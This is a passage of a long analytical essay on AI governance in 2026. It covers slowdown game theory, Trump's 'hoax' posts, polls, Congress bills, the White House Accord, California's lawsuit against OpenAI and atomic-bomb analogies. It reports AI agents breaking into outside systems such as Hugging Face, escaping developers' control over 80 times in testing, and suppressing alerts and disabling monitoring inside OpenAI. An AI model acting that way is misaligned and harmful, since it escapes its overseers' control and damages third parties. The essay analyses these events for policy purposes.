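|---|---|---|
| **Company A slows** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
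| **Company A races** | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

If B slows, A gets 60 points by racing and 50 by slowing. If B races, A gets 10 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for A either way, and B is in the same position, so both race and get 10 points each, when they could have had 50 each by slowing.

Verification can change this by letting each company slow down on the condition that the other does too. Anthropic had said in its earlier essay that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Suppose an evaluator catches A racing a quarter of the way through the agreed period, and B then races as well. A earns at the rate of 60 for the first quarter of the period and 10 for the rest, a total of 22.5, compared with 50 if it had kept its promise. A comes out ahead by cheating only if it can hide it for more than 80% of the period.

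But verification alone doesn't start a slowdown. If company A expects company B to race from the beginning, A still does better by racing. Each company has to trust that the other will start slowing at the same time.

A binding rule is stronger because it works whatever each company expects the other to do. Racing is worth 10 points more than slowing in both columns of the table, so any fine above 10 points makes slowing the better choice. If the government catches only half of the companies that race, the fine has to be above 20 points.

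By this analysis, companies would need firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties to make a private slowdown hold. Felstead observes that those same features help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement exists. A vague endorsement on X is legally safer, but it gives competitors almost no reason to slow down.

Among other simplifications, the table gives a lead the same value every month. If AI speeds up its own development, cheating briefly might secure a permanent advantage. If A's head start in the verification example made its 80-point share permanent, A would end up with 45 points, and the threat of being caught would hardly deter it. The table also gives the companies equal positions, but real companies are not equal, so their payoffs would differ.

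More than two companies are competing, and an agreement between the American ones would not bind Chinese developers. Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear losing the lead to China if they slow down alone. Investors add to the pressure not to slow down, since roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

Finally, the points measure only the companies' gains and losses. Most of the damage from a serious AI disaster would fall on other people, so the public has a stronger interest in a slowdown than the companies do.

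### Did the companies have other motives?

Ferguson suspected that the companies wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Regulation and an exemption would help them more together than separately. With regulation alone, the large companies would still have to compete with one another. An exemption alone would let them agree to slow down, but newcomers could then take their customers. With both, they could slow down while regulation kept newcomers out.

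Left-wing critics of large companies were also suspicious of the request for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it "a ruse", though they still wanted to find a suitable structure for talks on AI safety.

The companies' conduct offers some evidence against this theory. Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators before receiving any exemption, and OpenAI promised to follow. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin giving the public more confidence in its safety. But these commitments are a small burden compared with a real slowdown, so a company with purely commercial motives could have made them too. The companies would provide better evidence by supporting rules that hurt them more than their smaller competitors, such as heavy obligations that apply only to the most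 expensive models.

The planned share sales added to a suspicion Coxon had already faced, that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations. Warnings about a product's power could attract investors, but a promise to slow down could put them off. Companies selling shares to the public also have to disclose serious risks to their business, so the timing of the warnings fits honest disclosure as well as self-interest.

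Aronoff (2026) argued in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate their companies. That is a fair criticism of much of the coverage, but a less fair one of what Altman and Amodei said, because both called for federal safety requirements.

### Sacks's reply

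David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, told the companies to slow down if they wanted to and to stop asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wanted product liability, rather than government approval, to keep AI companies in line. Bolt (2026) presented Sacks's reply in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* as proof that the companies had never needed Washington's permission to slow down.

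Sacks was right about the law, since a company that slows down alone makes no agreement. His reply is also a good test of how seriously the companies take their own warnings. In the example above, a company would slow down alone if it thought its own racing lost it more than 30 points, rather than 20.

Anthropic had already said, in the statement that Downes quoted, that a pause by one lab would only change which lab was ahead. It had also warned that everyone could be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up.

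Competition in September supports part of that answer. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were close in ability and cost developers the same, so customers could easily switch. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a new model on 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay. If competitors were improving at the pace METR later estimated for Anthropic, a company that stopped for three months would fall behind by almost six months of progress at the earlier pace.

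But a company can slow down without stopping. OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks in August and still launched Astra on 3 September. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 15 September Altman was saying that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress and that pacing was not the same as stopping. So a large company, at least, can withstand a short delay. Nobody has shown that a company could slow down alone for a year and keep its customers, and after the open letter of 2023 no lab tried even a six-month pause.

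Every company may believe that its competitors are less careful, which weakens both the claim that a change of leader would make the world less safe and the argument for staying at a lab.

Sacks's preferred remedy, liability, could make slowing down worthwhile without an agreement between companies. It would work like the fine in the example. A company that expected to pay more than 10 points for the harm its racing caused others would do better to slow down. Strict European rules on product liability take effect on 9 December 2026. But victims can sue only after the harm has happened, must show who caused it, and cannot collect more than the company owns. Liability could make companies more careful about break-ins like those of the summer, but it offers much less protection against a disaster that would bankrupt the company responsible, and none against extinction.

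## How the United States government responded

The White House had planned in August 2026 to vet frontier models, and OpenAI submitted Astra to the government before its release, but under a voluntary agreement. The rules had been stricter under an order that President Biden signed in October 2023, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In September 2026, the heads of the AI companies asked him for binding rules that would go further than Biden's order.

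### Trump's "hoax" posts

Trump rejected the idea of slowing AI down within a day of Amodei's essay. On 13 September, during a visit to Ireland, he called people who wanted to do so a negative force, according to *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026). The next day, in a series of posts on Truth Social, his social network, he wrote that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX", and compared the warnings to the Russia investigation, his two impeachments and warnings about climate change.

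Trump also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said "the only one that is happy about it is China". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he said the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". As proof, he said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk. Trump was therefore willing to restrict AI companies, but he objected to general rules that would apply whoever was president.

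Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Companies have asked for regulation before. The tobacco company Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes, and its smaller competitors complained that the law would protect its lead. Trump's own officials made the same complaint about the AI companies when they accused them of "moat-digging". The administration was arguing both that regulation would ruin these companies and that it would shield them from competition, which could be true of different rules but is unlikely to be true of the same ones.

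Trump's main argument was about China. He wrote that whoever wins AI, wins, and that President Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. Stan notes that Trump did not say where Xi had announced this. *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (CNA, 2026) also reports that Trump said the United States must keep its lead.

A slowdown would use up a lead gradually. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and both countries now progress equally fast. If the Americans slowed to three quarters of their present pace while China kept to its own, the lead would last two years. At half pace it would last one year, and if they stopped altogether, six months. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers depend partly on copying American advances, because they would then slow down too. So Trump was right that a country that slowed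 down alone for long enough would lose its lead, but it could slow down briefly and stay ahead.

The argument also assumes that whoever builds the most capable AI will control it, which Amodei and Pachocki doubted. If they are right, an uncontrolled American system could be as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one. Amodei's plan for a slowdown also kept export controls on China and sought an understanding with its government.

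ABC News reports that Trump phoned Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, during a podcast recording that day, and the two agreed that there was too much alarmism. Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson also backed Trump, though Vance was less dismissive than the president. He told AI companies not to come to the government for regulation, but added that "if you're building Frankenstein, number one, you should stop".

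### What the polls measured

Polls that week suggested that most voters disagreed with the president. Hashim and colleagues had collected several results by 18 September, including a Politico poll published on 16 September.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How great is the risk that AI "will destroy humanity"? (Politico) | 63% said at least moderate; 17% of both Trump and Harris voters said "almost certain to happen" |
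| Are AI executives "telling the truth about real dangers"? | 60% of the electorate and 65% of swing voters said yes |
| Should the US slow AI down to make it safe, "even if that means China gets ahead of us"? | 60% said yes |
| Will AI cause mass unemployment? | 80% said somewhat or very likely |

The 63% figure is good evidence that worry about AI is widespread and that Trump's voters share it, but it doesn't show that most Americans expect to die because of AI, and it can't be compared with Hubinger's 10%. "Moderate" has no fixed meaning, and someone who thinks there is a 2% chance of extinction could reasonably call that a moderate risk. "Almost certain" is clearer, but 17% is a startling share for a view that very few AI researchers hold, and some of those people were probably expressing dislike or dread of AI rather than estimating a probability.

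The question about China tests Trump's argument more directly because it includes the downside of slowing down. It still favors a slowdown, because it is worded as if going slower would make AI safe. People might answer differently if they were told that a slowdown could let China get ahead without making AI safer.

Only a poll that asked the same question before and after Coxon's resignation could show whether opinion changed in September, but older surveys suggest that much of the worry already existed. In May 2023, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 American adults found that 61% thought AI posed risks to humanity. Its wording was milder than Politico's, so the two figures do not establish a trend, but they make it doubtful that the ten days created the majority.

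Pew Research Center has consistently asked, over a longer period, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and was still 50% in June 2025. Opinion on AI can therefore change quickly or hold steady through two years of heavy news coverage.

Worry about AI was also not yet deciding many votes. The pollster David Shor ranked it 22nd among voters' most important issues, about level with crime. That gave Trump some room to take an unpopular position. He claimed that the backlash was a Democratic hoax, but Stan (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* that this was hard to reconcile with a poll in which 47% of Republicans opposed data centres.

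### Congress

Some Republicans in close races distanced themselves from the president. Senator Susan Collins of Maine wanted to balance AI's promise against its risks, and Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate, said "we must slow down development of AI". Democrats called on Congress to act, although their leaders still put the cost of living first in the midterm campaign. Barack Obama wrote that voluntary standards set by a handful of technology companies would not be enough.

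Congress could build on several bills from 2025, introduced by senators of both parties, that would have dealt with parts of the problem.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Require government testing of the largest models |
| AI LEAD Act | Dick Durbin (Democrat), Josh Hawley (Republican) | Let people sue AI developers for harm under product liability law |
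| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Chuck Grassley (Republican), Chris Coons (Democrat) | Protect employees who report AI dangers from retaliation |

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is the closest to what Amodei and Altman requested. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to hand over information about their models on request and could not deploy a model without complying, which is somewhat like needing a licence. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to propose a permanent oversight system to Congress.

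Even this bill might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the July agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a check before deployment would have come too late or not at all. To address the summer's failures, a law would have to cover how companies use models internally and give someone the power to stop a dangerous test while it is running.

The liability bill is closer to what Sacks wanted. The whistleblower bill would have mattered more to the OpenAI employees who spoke anonymously to Reuters about the German wiki than to Coxon, who revealed no secrets and had already resigned.

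The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that both houses have not passed by then must be reintroduced. Amodei's second essay on pacing, published in November, still contained an "early outline" of federal legislation. The outline combined risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators with limits on the speed of AI development, and those limits go well beyond the three bills of 2025.

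### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, Trump and the heads of AI companies signed a one-page safety agreement at the White House. The agreement, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That name is slightly misleading, because the Accord covers today's frontier models as well as systems far beyond human ability. Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage.

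Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* lists six company leaders who signed beside Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. Altman gave the keynote at an OpenAI event that day. Microsoft did not sign, though Nadella had backed pacing two weeks earlier and the company had published its own code of conduct.

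The signatories promised "four layers of controls and audits". The table sets each one against what happened at OpenAI in the summer.

| Layer | Commitment | OpenAI before and during the July attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent unintended hacking | Its chain-of-thought monitors did not cover the evaluation |
| 2 | Give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that problems are fixed | Staff saw an alert in June and let the test continue |
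| 3 | Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls | METR investigated only after the attack |
| 4 | Have an independent committee of the board oversee the work and receive reports | It had had a safety committee of this kind since 2024 |

The second and third layers are the most useful. A team responsible for getting problems fixed might have taken the June alert more seriously, and an outside auditor could have asked why nobody was monitoring such a risky test. The fourth layer would have changed little at OpenAI, because a committee can act only on the warnings that reach it. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the first break-ins.

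The first layer commits companies to ensuring that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a direct response to the summer's break-ins. However, it requires monitoring "during training and deployment", and the July attack happened during an evaluation of an unreleased model. A company that wanted to avoid the commitment could argue that such an evaluation is neither training nor deployment.

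The third layer is also weaker than Amodei's proposal. The auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so it could pass with poor controls that worked as designed. Amodei wanted evaluators to examine training and report incidents as well. He later wrote that the Accord had "advocated similar steps", which is accurate, though the Accord did not require them.

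Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it created no fines and gave no agency the power to inspect a company or stop a model. Free Press Journal writes that the document "mandates" the four layers, but the same article describes it as voluntary. The structure resembles the system American law requires for company accounts, with internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee of directors. Congress made that system compulsory after Enron collapsed. Executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison, but the Accord has no similar penalty for executives who ignore it.

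The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership. The document mentions possible future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says Washington is considering whether to give it legal force. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interprets the document as a decision to stay with self-regulation. Duball's reading fits the text better, because a vague reference to later laws doesn't commit the government to anything.

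Supporters of light regulation were fairly pleased with the joint commitment. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The Accord was less of a change from Trump's September position than its title suggests. He had written that a strong president was the only guardrail AI needed, while the Accord he signed called for outside auditors. But he had also dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity, and the four layers concern hacking, biological and chemical threats, and how well companies' controls work. They do not include the limit on the pace of development that he had attacked. The White House also discussed AI safety with Beijing that month and agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents.

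### California sues OpenAI

California sought a court order to require what the Accord had left voluntary. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena on the 30th, the day after the signing. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's non-profit and commercial arms, in San Francisco Superior Court.

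California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about it. Bonta argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew, or should have known, to be flawed. He rejects the idea of "rogue" AI systems running amok.

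Bonta relies on two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with rights shared by a whole community, such as polluting a river, and he applies it to the danger that OpenAI's tests pose to anyone with a computer on the internet. California also has a law for frontier models, SB 53, but its duty to report incidents mostly concerns death, injury or catastrophic risk, so the older laws fit a break-in at another company more naturally.

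The complaint newly alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The number does not show how serious the other incidents were, since an agent that posts an unwanted note and one that seizes a research cluster might both count. Bonta says he cannot tell how serious they were because OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

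OpenAI's account of the June alert supports much of the claim about foreseeability. The complaint is less reliable on how OpenAI discovered its loss of control. It states that OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says an alert about its own research systems led to the discovery.

### What California wants and how OpenAI replied

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also wants the company to return money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the violations, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

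The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation per defendant, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a negligible sum for a company valued at around $1.4 trillion. If the court instead counted every misleading statement that reached a customer, a million statements would cost each defendant $2.5 billion. California courts have accepted this second way of counting. In 2022 an appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, based on many thousands of separate communications.

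The court order could matter more than the money. A judge could require OpenAI to monitor its tests or keep them properly sealed, and punish it for disobeying. California has won a large nuisance case before, when courts made former manufacturers of lead paint pay to remove it from old homes. But the lead paint was still in the homes, whereas OpenAI can say it has already fixed the conditions that led to the July attack. Since August it has described more isolated test environments, tighter internet restrictions and additional monitoring. Bonta answers that the danger continues, citing OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

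OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had taken steps since July that included publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. He also said it would keep working with Bonta's office on safety standards for the whole industry (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

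Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also broke into outside systems. That is a reason for California to look at those companies too, but it does not rebut the accusation that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards. OpenAI's published reports are a better defence, though Bonta is using some of them as evidence. His use of them could make other companies more reluctant to disclose incidents unless a law requires every company to do so.

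Bonta repeated the main accusation in his newsletter on 22 November, writing that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). If a court accepts that broken safety assurances can be a fraudulent business practice, the Accord's promises may bind its signatories legally as well as morally. A state could argue that the companies told the public their models were under four layers of control when they were not.

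## The comparison with the atomic bomb

In their 19 September article, Bensinger and Seetharaman wrote that humanity had not "grappled so seriously with its own demise" since the invention of the nuclear bomb more than 80 years earlier. They attributed this view to "some AI safety advocates and researchers", whom they did not name.

The claim is about how seriously people are discussing the end of humanity, so it doesn't mean that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons. The article's headline mentioned neither the bomb nor extinction. In the second paragraph, however, the reporters made a stronger claim without attributing it to anyone, writing that the labs' own creations had "threatened to break humanity itself". The summer's break-ins are far from enough evidence for that claim.

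AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026) recalled an older comparison, from 2023, when hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures, including the heads of leading American labs, asked the world to take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war. People could sign that statement without thinking the dangers were equal.

Even the attributed claim is historically doubtful. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, many people feared a nuclear war within days, and in June 1982 about a million people marched in New York for disarmament. The claim is easier to defend if it means that no technology developed since the bomb has raised such fears, though climate change and engineered diseases have also alarmed many people.

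### People who feared what they were building

At a lunch in New York in December 2025, someone asked Altman whether he felt like J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the design of the atomic bomb. Altman replied that AI would change the course of history over many years and that he felt the weight of responsibility.

Both men led the development of something they considered dangerous, but Altman has more control over what happens to it. Oppenheimer worked on a military project, and President Truman's government decided how to use the bomb. Altman can decide whether to release a model, subject to his board and the law.

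In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Gibbons criticises much of the nuclear analogy but finds it helpful here because it highlights the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. Unlike a missile, which kills within the hour, a released model does damage later, when people misuse it. Voters can also remove a president, but not the head of an AI company.

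The bomb's scientists had much less say. In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. The Franck Report argued that other countries would catch up within a few years and that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control. It proposed a demonstration on uninhabited land. Oppenheimer and three other scientific advisers replied that no demonstration was likely to end the war, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later.

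Franck's group correctly predicted the arms race before the public knew that the bomb existed. This partly answers critics who dismissed Coxon's warning because he produced no documents. But the group was predicting how governments would react to a weapon whose workings it understood, while Coxon and Hubinger were predicting the behaviour of systems that nobody has built.

The Common Dreams opinion piece *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) argues that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a profound responsibility. The Franck Report is an awkward example of that influence, because the government overruled it. The argument fits AI better, because AI companies compete for researchers and several of the people giving the warnings run them.

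### Why they carried on

*Why would anyone build it?* (Tallarita, 2026) defends the parallel by looking at why the physicists kept working. Many believed that someone would inevitably build the bomb, and they also feared the enemy. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham, wrote that the bomb might be unsuitable for Britain to use because it would probably kill large numbers of civilians. But they added that Germany might be developing one, and that the most effective reply would be to threaten Germany with a similar weapon.

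James Chadwick, who later led the British mission to the Manhattan Project, realised in the spring of 1941 that some country would build the bomb. He started taking sleeping pills and said 28 years later that he had taken them every night since.

Tallarita thinks some people also cannot fully believe in a catastrophe they accept in theory, and admits having this problem with AI. Tallarita concludes that if superintelligence is possible, someone will very probably build it, for some of the same reasons.

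The history also suggests that builders should check whether their reasons for building still hold. Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. American intelligence found strong evidence of this in late 1944, but the American project continued. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, when he learned that the Germans had stopped. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience.

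AI companies can see that their competitors exist, because they can buy their products. They know much less about how careless those competitors are.

### Could the bomb have set fire to the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. Fusion releases energy, which might heat more air and spread the reaction around the planet. Oppenheimer took a train to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory. Hans Bethe, who later led theoretical work at Los Alamos, calculated that such a runaway reaction was extremely unlikely.

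Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a secret 1946 report, which *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains. The reaction can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses energy. Hot electrons give off X-rays, which carry energy away because air is transparent to them. The report's "safety factor" is the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of gain, and the reaction dies out if this factor is above 1.

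Teller's team deliberately exaggerated the danger, for instance by assuming that nitrogen fuses more readily than it does. The lowest safety factor they found was still about 1.6, according to a comment by the historian Alex Wellerstein in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023). That factor was for air at many tens of billions of degrees, whereas a bomb heats the air to only a few million. Experiments in the 1950s confirmed that the team had overestimated how readily nitrogen fuses.

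Today's AI developers look reckless by Compton's standard. He reportedly said he would stop the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million. A 10% risk is about 33,000 times that limit (0.1 ÷ 0.000003). Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study gave a risk of 0.12%, which is 400 times the limit.

The number has a weak source, however. It comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl S. Buck, published 17 years after Compton's talk with Oppenheimer. The passage, which Inside Science reproduces, is Buck's paraphrase and adds that calculation "proved the figures slightly less". Compton described the same talk in his memoir, *Atomic Quest*, but Wiescher and Langanke's summary of his account mentions only a need for further experiments, not a limit. Some later writers also changed the number. Horgan gives it as one in three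 million, which is nine times stricter.

Bethe told Horgan in 1991 that Compton had never seen the calculations that settled the question. The 1946 report compared rates of energy gain and loss, which does not produce a probability, so it is hard to see how anyone could have calculated a chance of slightly less than three in a million. When Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived the number in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition was "simply impossible".

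Bethe had been more careful at first. According to Time, he told a Senate committee soon after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". He also called the public's concern "very well taken" in an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Bethe, 1946). Wellerstein suspects that Bethe later tired of the subject and played down how much worry had remained in 1945. In 1951, before the first full test of a hydrogen bomb, Teller asked another group to redo the calculation, and they reached essentially the same conclusion.

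Alex Zhao of OpenAI, commenting on the July letter about pacing, wrote that the Manhattan Project had thought it might ignite the atmosphere and had run its test anyway. This is misleading, because the physicists who had done the calculations were confident that the test would not ignite the atmosphere. AI developers have no equation that could give them similar confidence, so comparing the kinds of evidence is more useful than comparing 10% with a limit that Compton may never have set.

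Good physicists still made serious mistakes. The hydrogen bomb that the United States tested on 1 March 1954 was expected to yield four to six megatons but yielded about fourteen, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*. Its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. If experts can overlook a reaction in a weapon they designed, AI developers who admit they don't fully understand their models have more reason to leave a wide margin for error.

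### A weapon and a product

The atomic bombs killed more than 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the end of 1945, so governments that later negotiated over nuclear weapons did not have to argue about whether the weapons worked. No AI system has shown comparable destructive power. Nobody has demonstrated that AI or nuclear war would cause human extinction, but forecasts about nuclear war are based on a weapon whose effects are known.

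AI is also harder to restrict than nuclear weapons because it is useful to ordinary people, including those who write software or study diseases. Gibbons quotes two experts who argued in Foreign Affairs that releasing a general and improvable capability to the public has no parallel in nuclear weapons.

Supporters of faster development have used the analogy too. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons wants the government to have time to deal with AI's dangers, and a crash programme would reduce that time.

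Materials are the most important part of the comparison for anyone who hopes to copy nuclear controls for AI. Ord writes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that the American uranium bomb required about 10 tonnes of natural uranium. Separating out the usable uranium took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget. A country that stole the bomb's design still had to obtain and separate the uranium.

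A finished AI model is a file, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run it, as Hugging Face did when it downloaded GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack. Specialised processors are the nearest equivalent to uranium, but training a frontier model takes far more of them than running one copy. Controls on processors can therefore slow a competitor's research without stopping the use of a stolen or published model.

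By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but Ord notes that low-grade ore was too common for this control to keep uranium scarce in the long run.

An attempt to keep nuclear research secret also failed. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues not to publish work on nuclear chain reactions. A team in France published anyway, and a week after its second article German officials held a secret meeting on fission. Voluntary restraint among AI companies could fail in the same way if one capable developer refuses to take part.

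Ord recommends reading the history of the atomic bomb as an account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land", which can reveal dangers but not forecast how AI will develop. He points out that the bomb was a weapon built by governments during a total war, while companies may do much of the work on newer technologies.

### Checking that others keep their promises

The nuclear agreements differed greatly in how much inspection they required.

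| Proposal or treaty | What it would limit | How others could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All dangerous nuclear work | An international authority would run the plants and inspect countries | Never took effect |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Mostly from outside, for example by detecting radioactive debris | Testing moved underground |
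| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of weapons to more countries | Inspectors account for uranium and plutonium | Nine countries have nuclear weapons today |

The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations, failed largely because of the order of its steps. The United States would give up its bombs only once international control was working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to give them up first. The Soviet Union was also building its own bomb and did not want inspectors on its territory. Amodei's plan has a similar difficulty, because the United States would seek an understanding with China while keeping its lead in processors through export controls.

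The test ban succeeded partly because it did not cover underground tests, which were the hardest to check. They can look like earthquakes from far away, and the two sides left them out because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Most of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests took place underground.

A limit on AI capabilities would be more like a ban on underground tests. Outsiders can see a large data centre and estimate its power use, but they can't see a better training method. Checking such a limit would require people inside the companies, which is why Amodei began with embedded evaluators. A rule that covered only public releases would be easier to check, but it would miss internal models like the one behind most of the July attack.

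The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better precedent for slowing the spread of a technology than for stopping it. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, which is a considerable success, though the treaty is only one reason for it. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme until after the Gulf War of 1991. They also had physical material to count, which AI inspectors would not have with copies of a model. Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists, have argued that restricting AI to a few hands would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power, and that governments should invest in defences instead.

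When asked in 1965 about opening talks with the Soviet Union to halt the spread of nuclear weapons, Oppenheimer said it was "twenty years too late" and should have happened the day after the first test, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. The major treaties took about two decades, while Amodei thought a dangerous swarm might be 6 to 12 months away.

Governments reached agreement faster after a scare when they asked less of each other. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the test ban that August. The hotline required no inspections, and neither does the AI incident hotline that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026.

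## How China responded

Less than two weeks before China agreed to that hotline, its officials and state media had responded to Amodei's essay with suspicion. Western headlines tended not to distinguish between the two, as in Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). The "Cold War script" accusation came from an editorial in Global Times, a tabloid in the Communist Party's People's Daily group that is often blunter than Chinese diplomats.

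### What the ministries said

On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence service, had also recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks, so Chinese officials also considered the danger real.

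China also has its own plans for international rules. On July 17, President Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech calling for a "just and equitable" system of global AI governance (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*). Asia Times reported that China formed AI partnerships there with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South.

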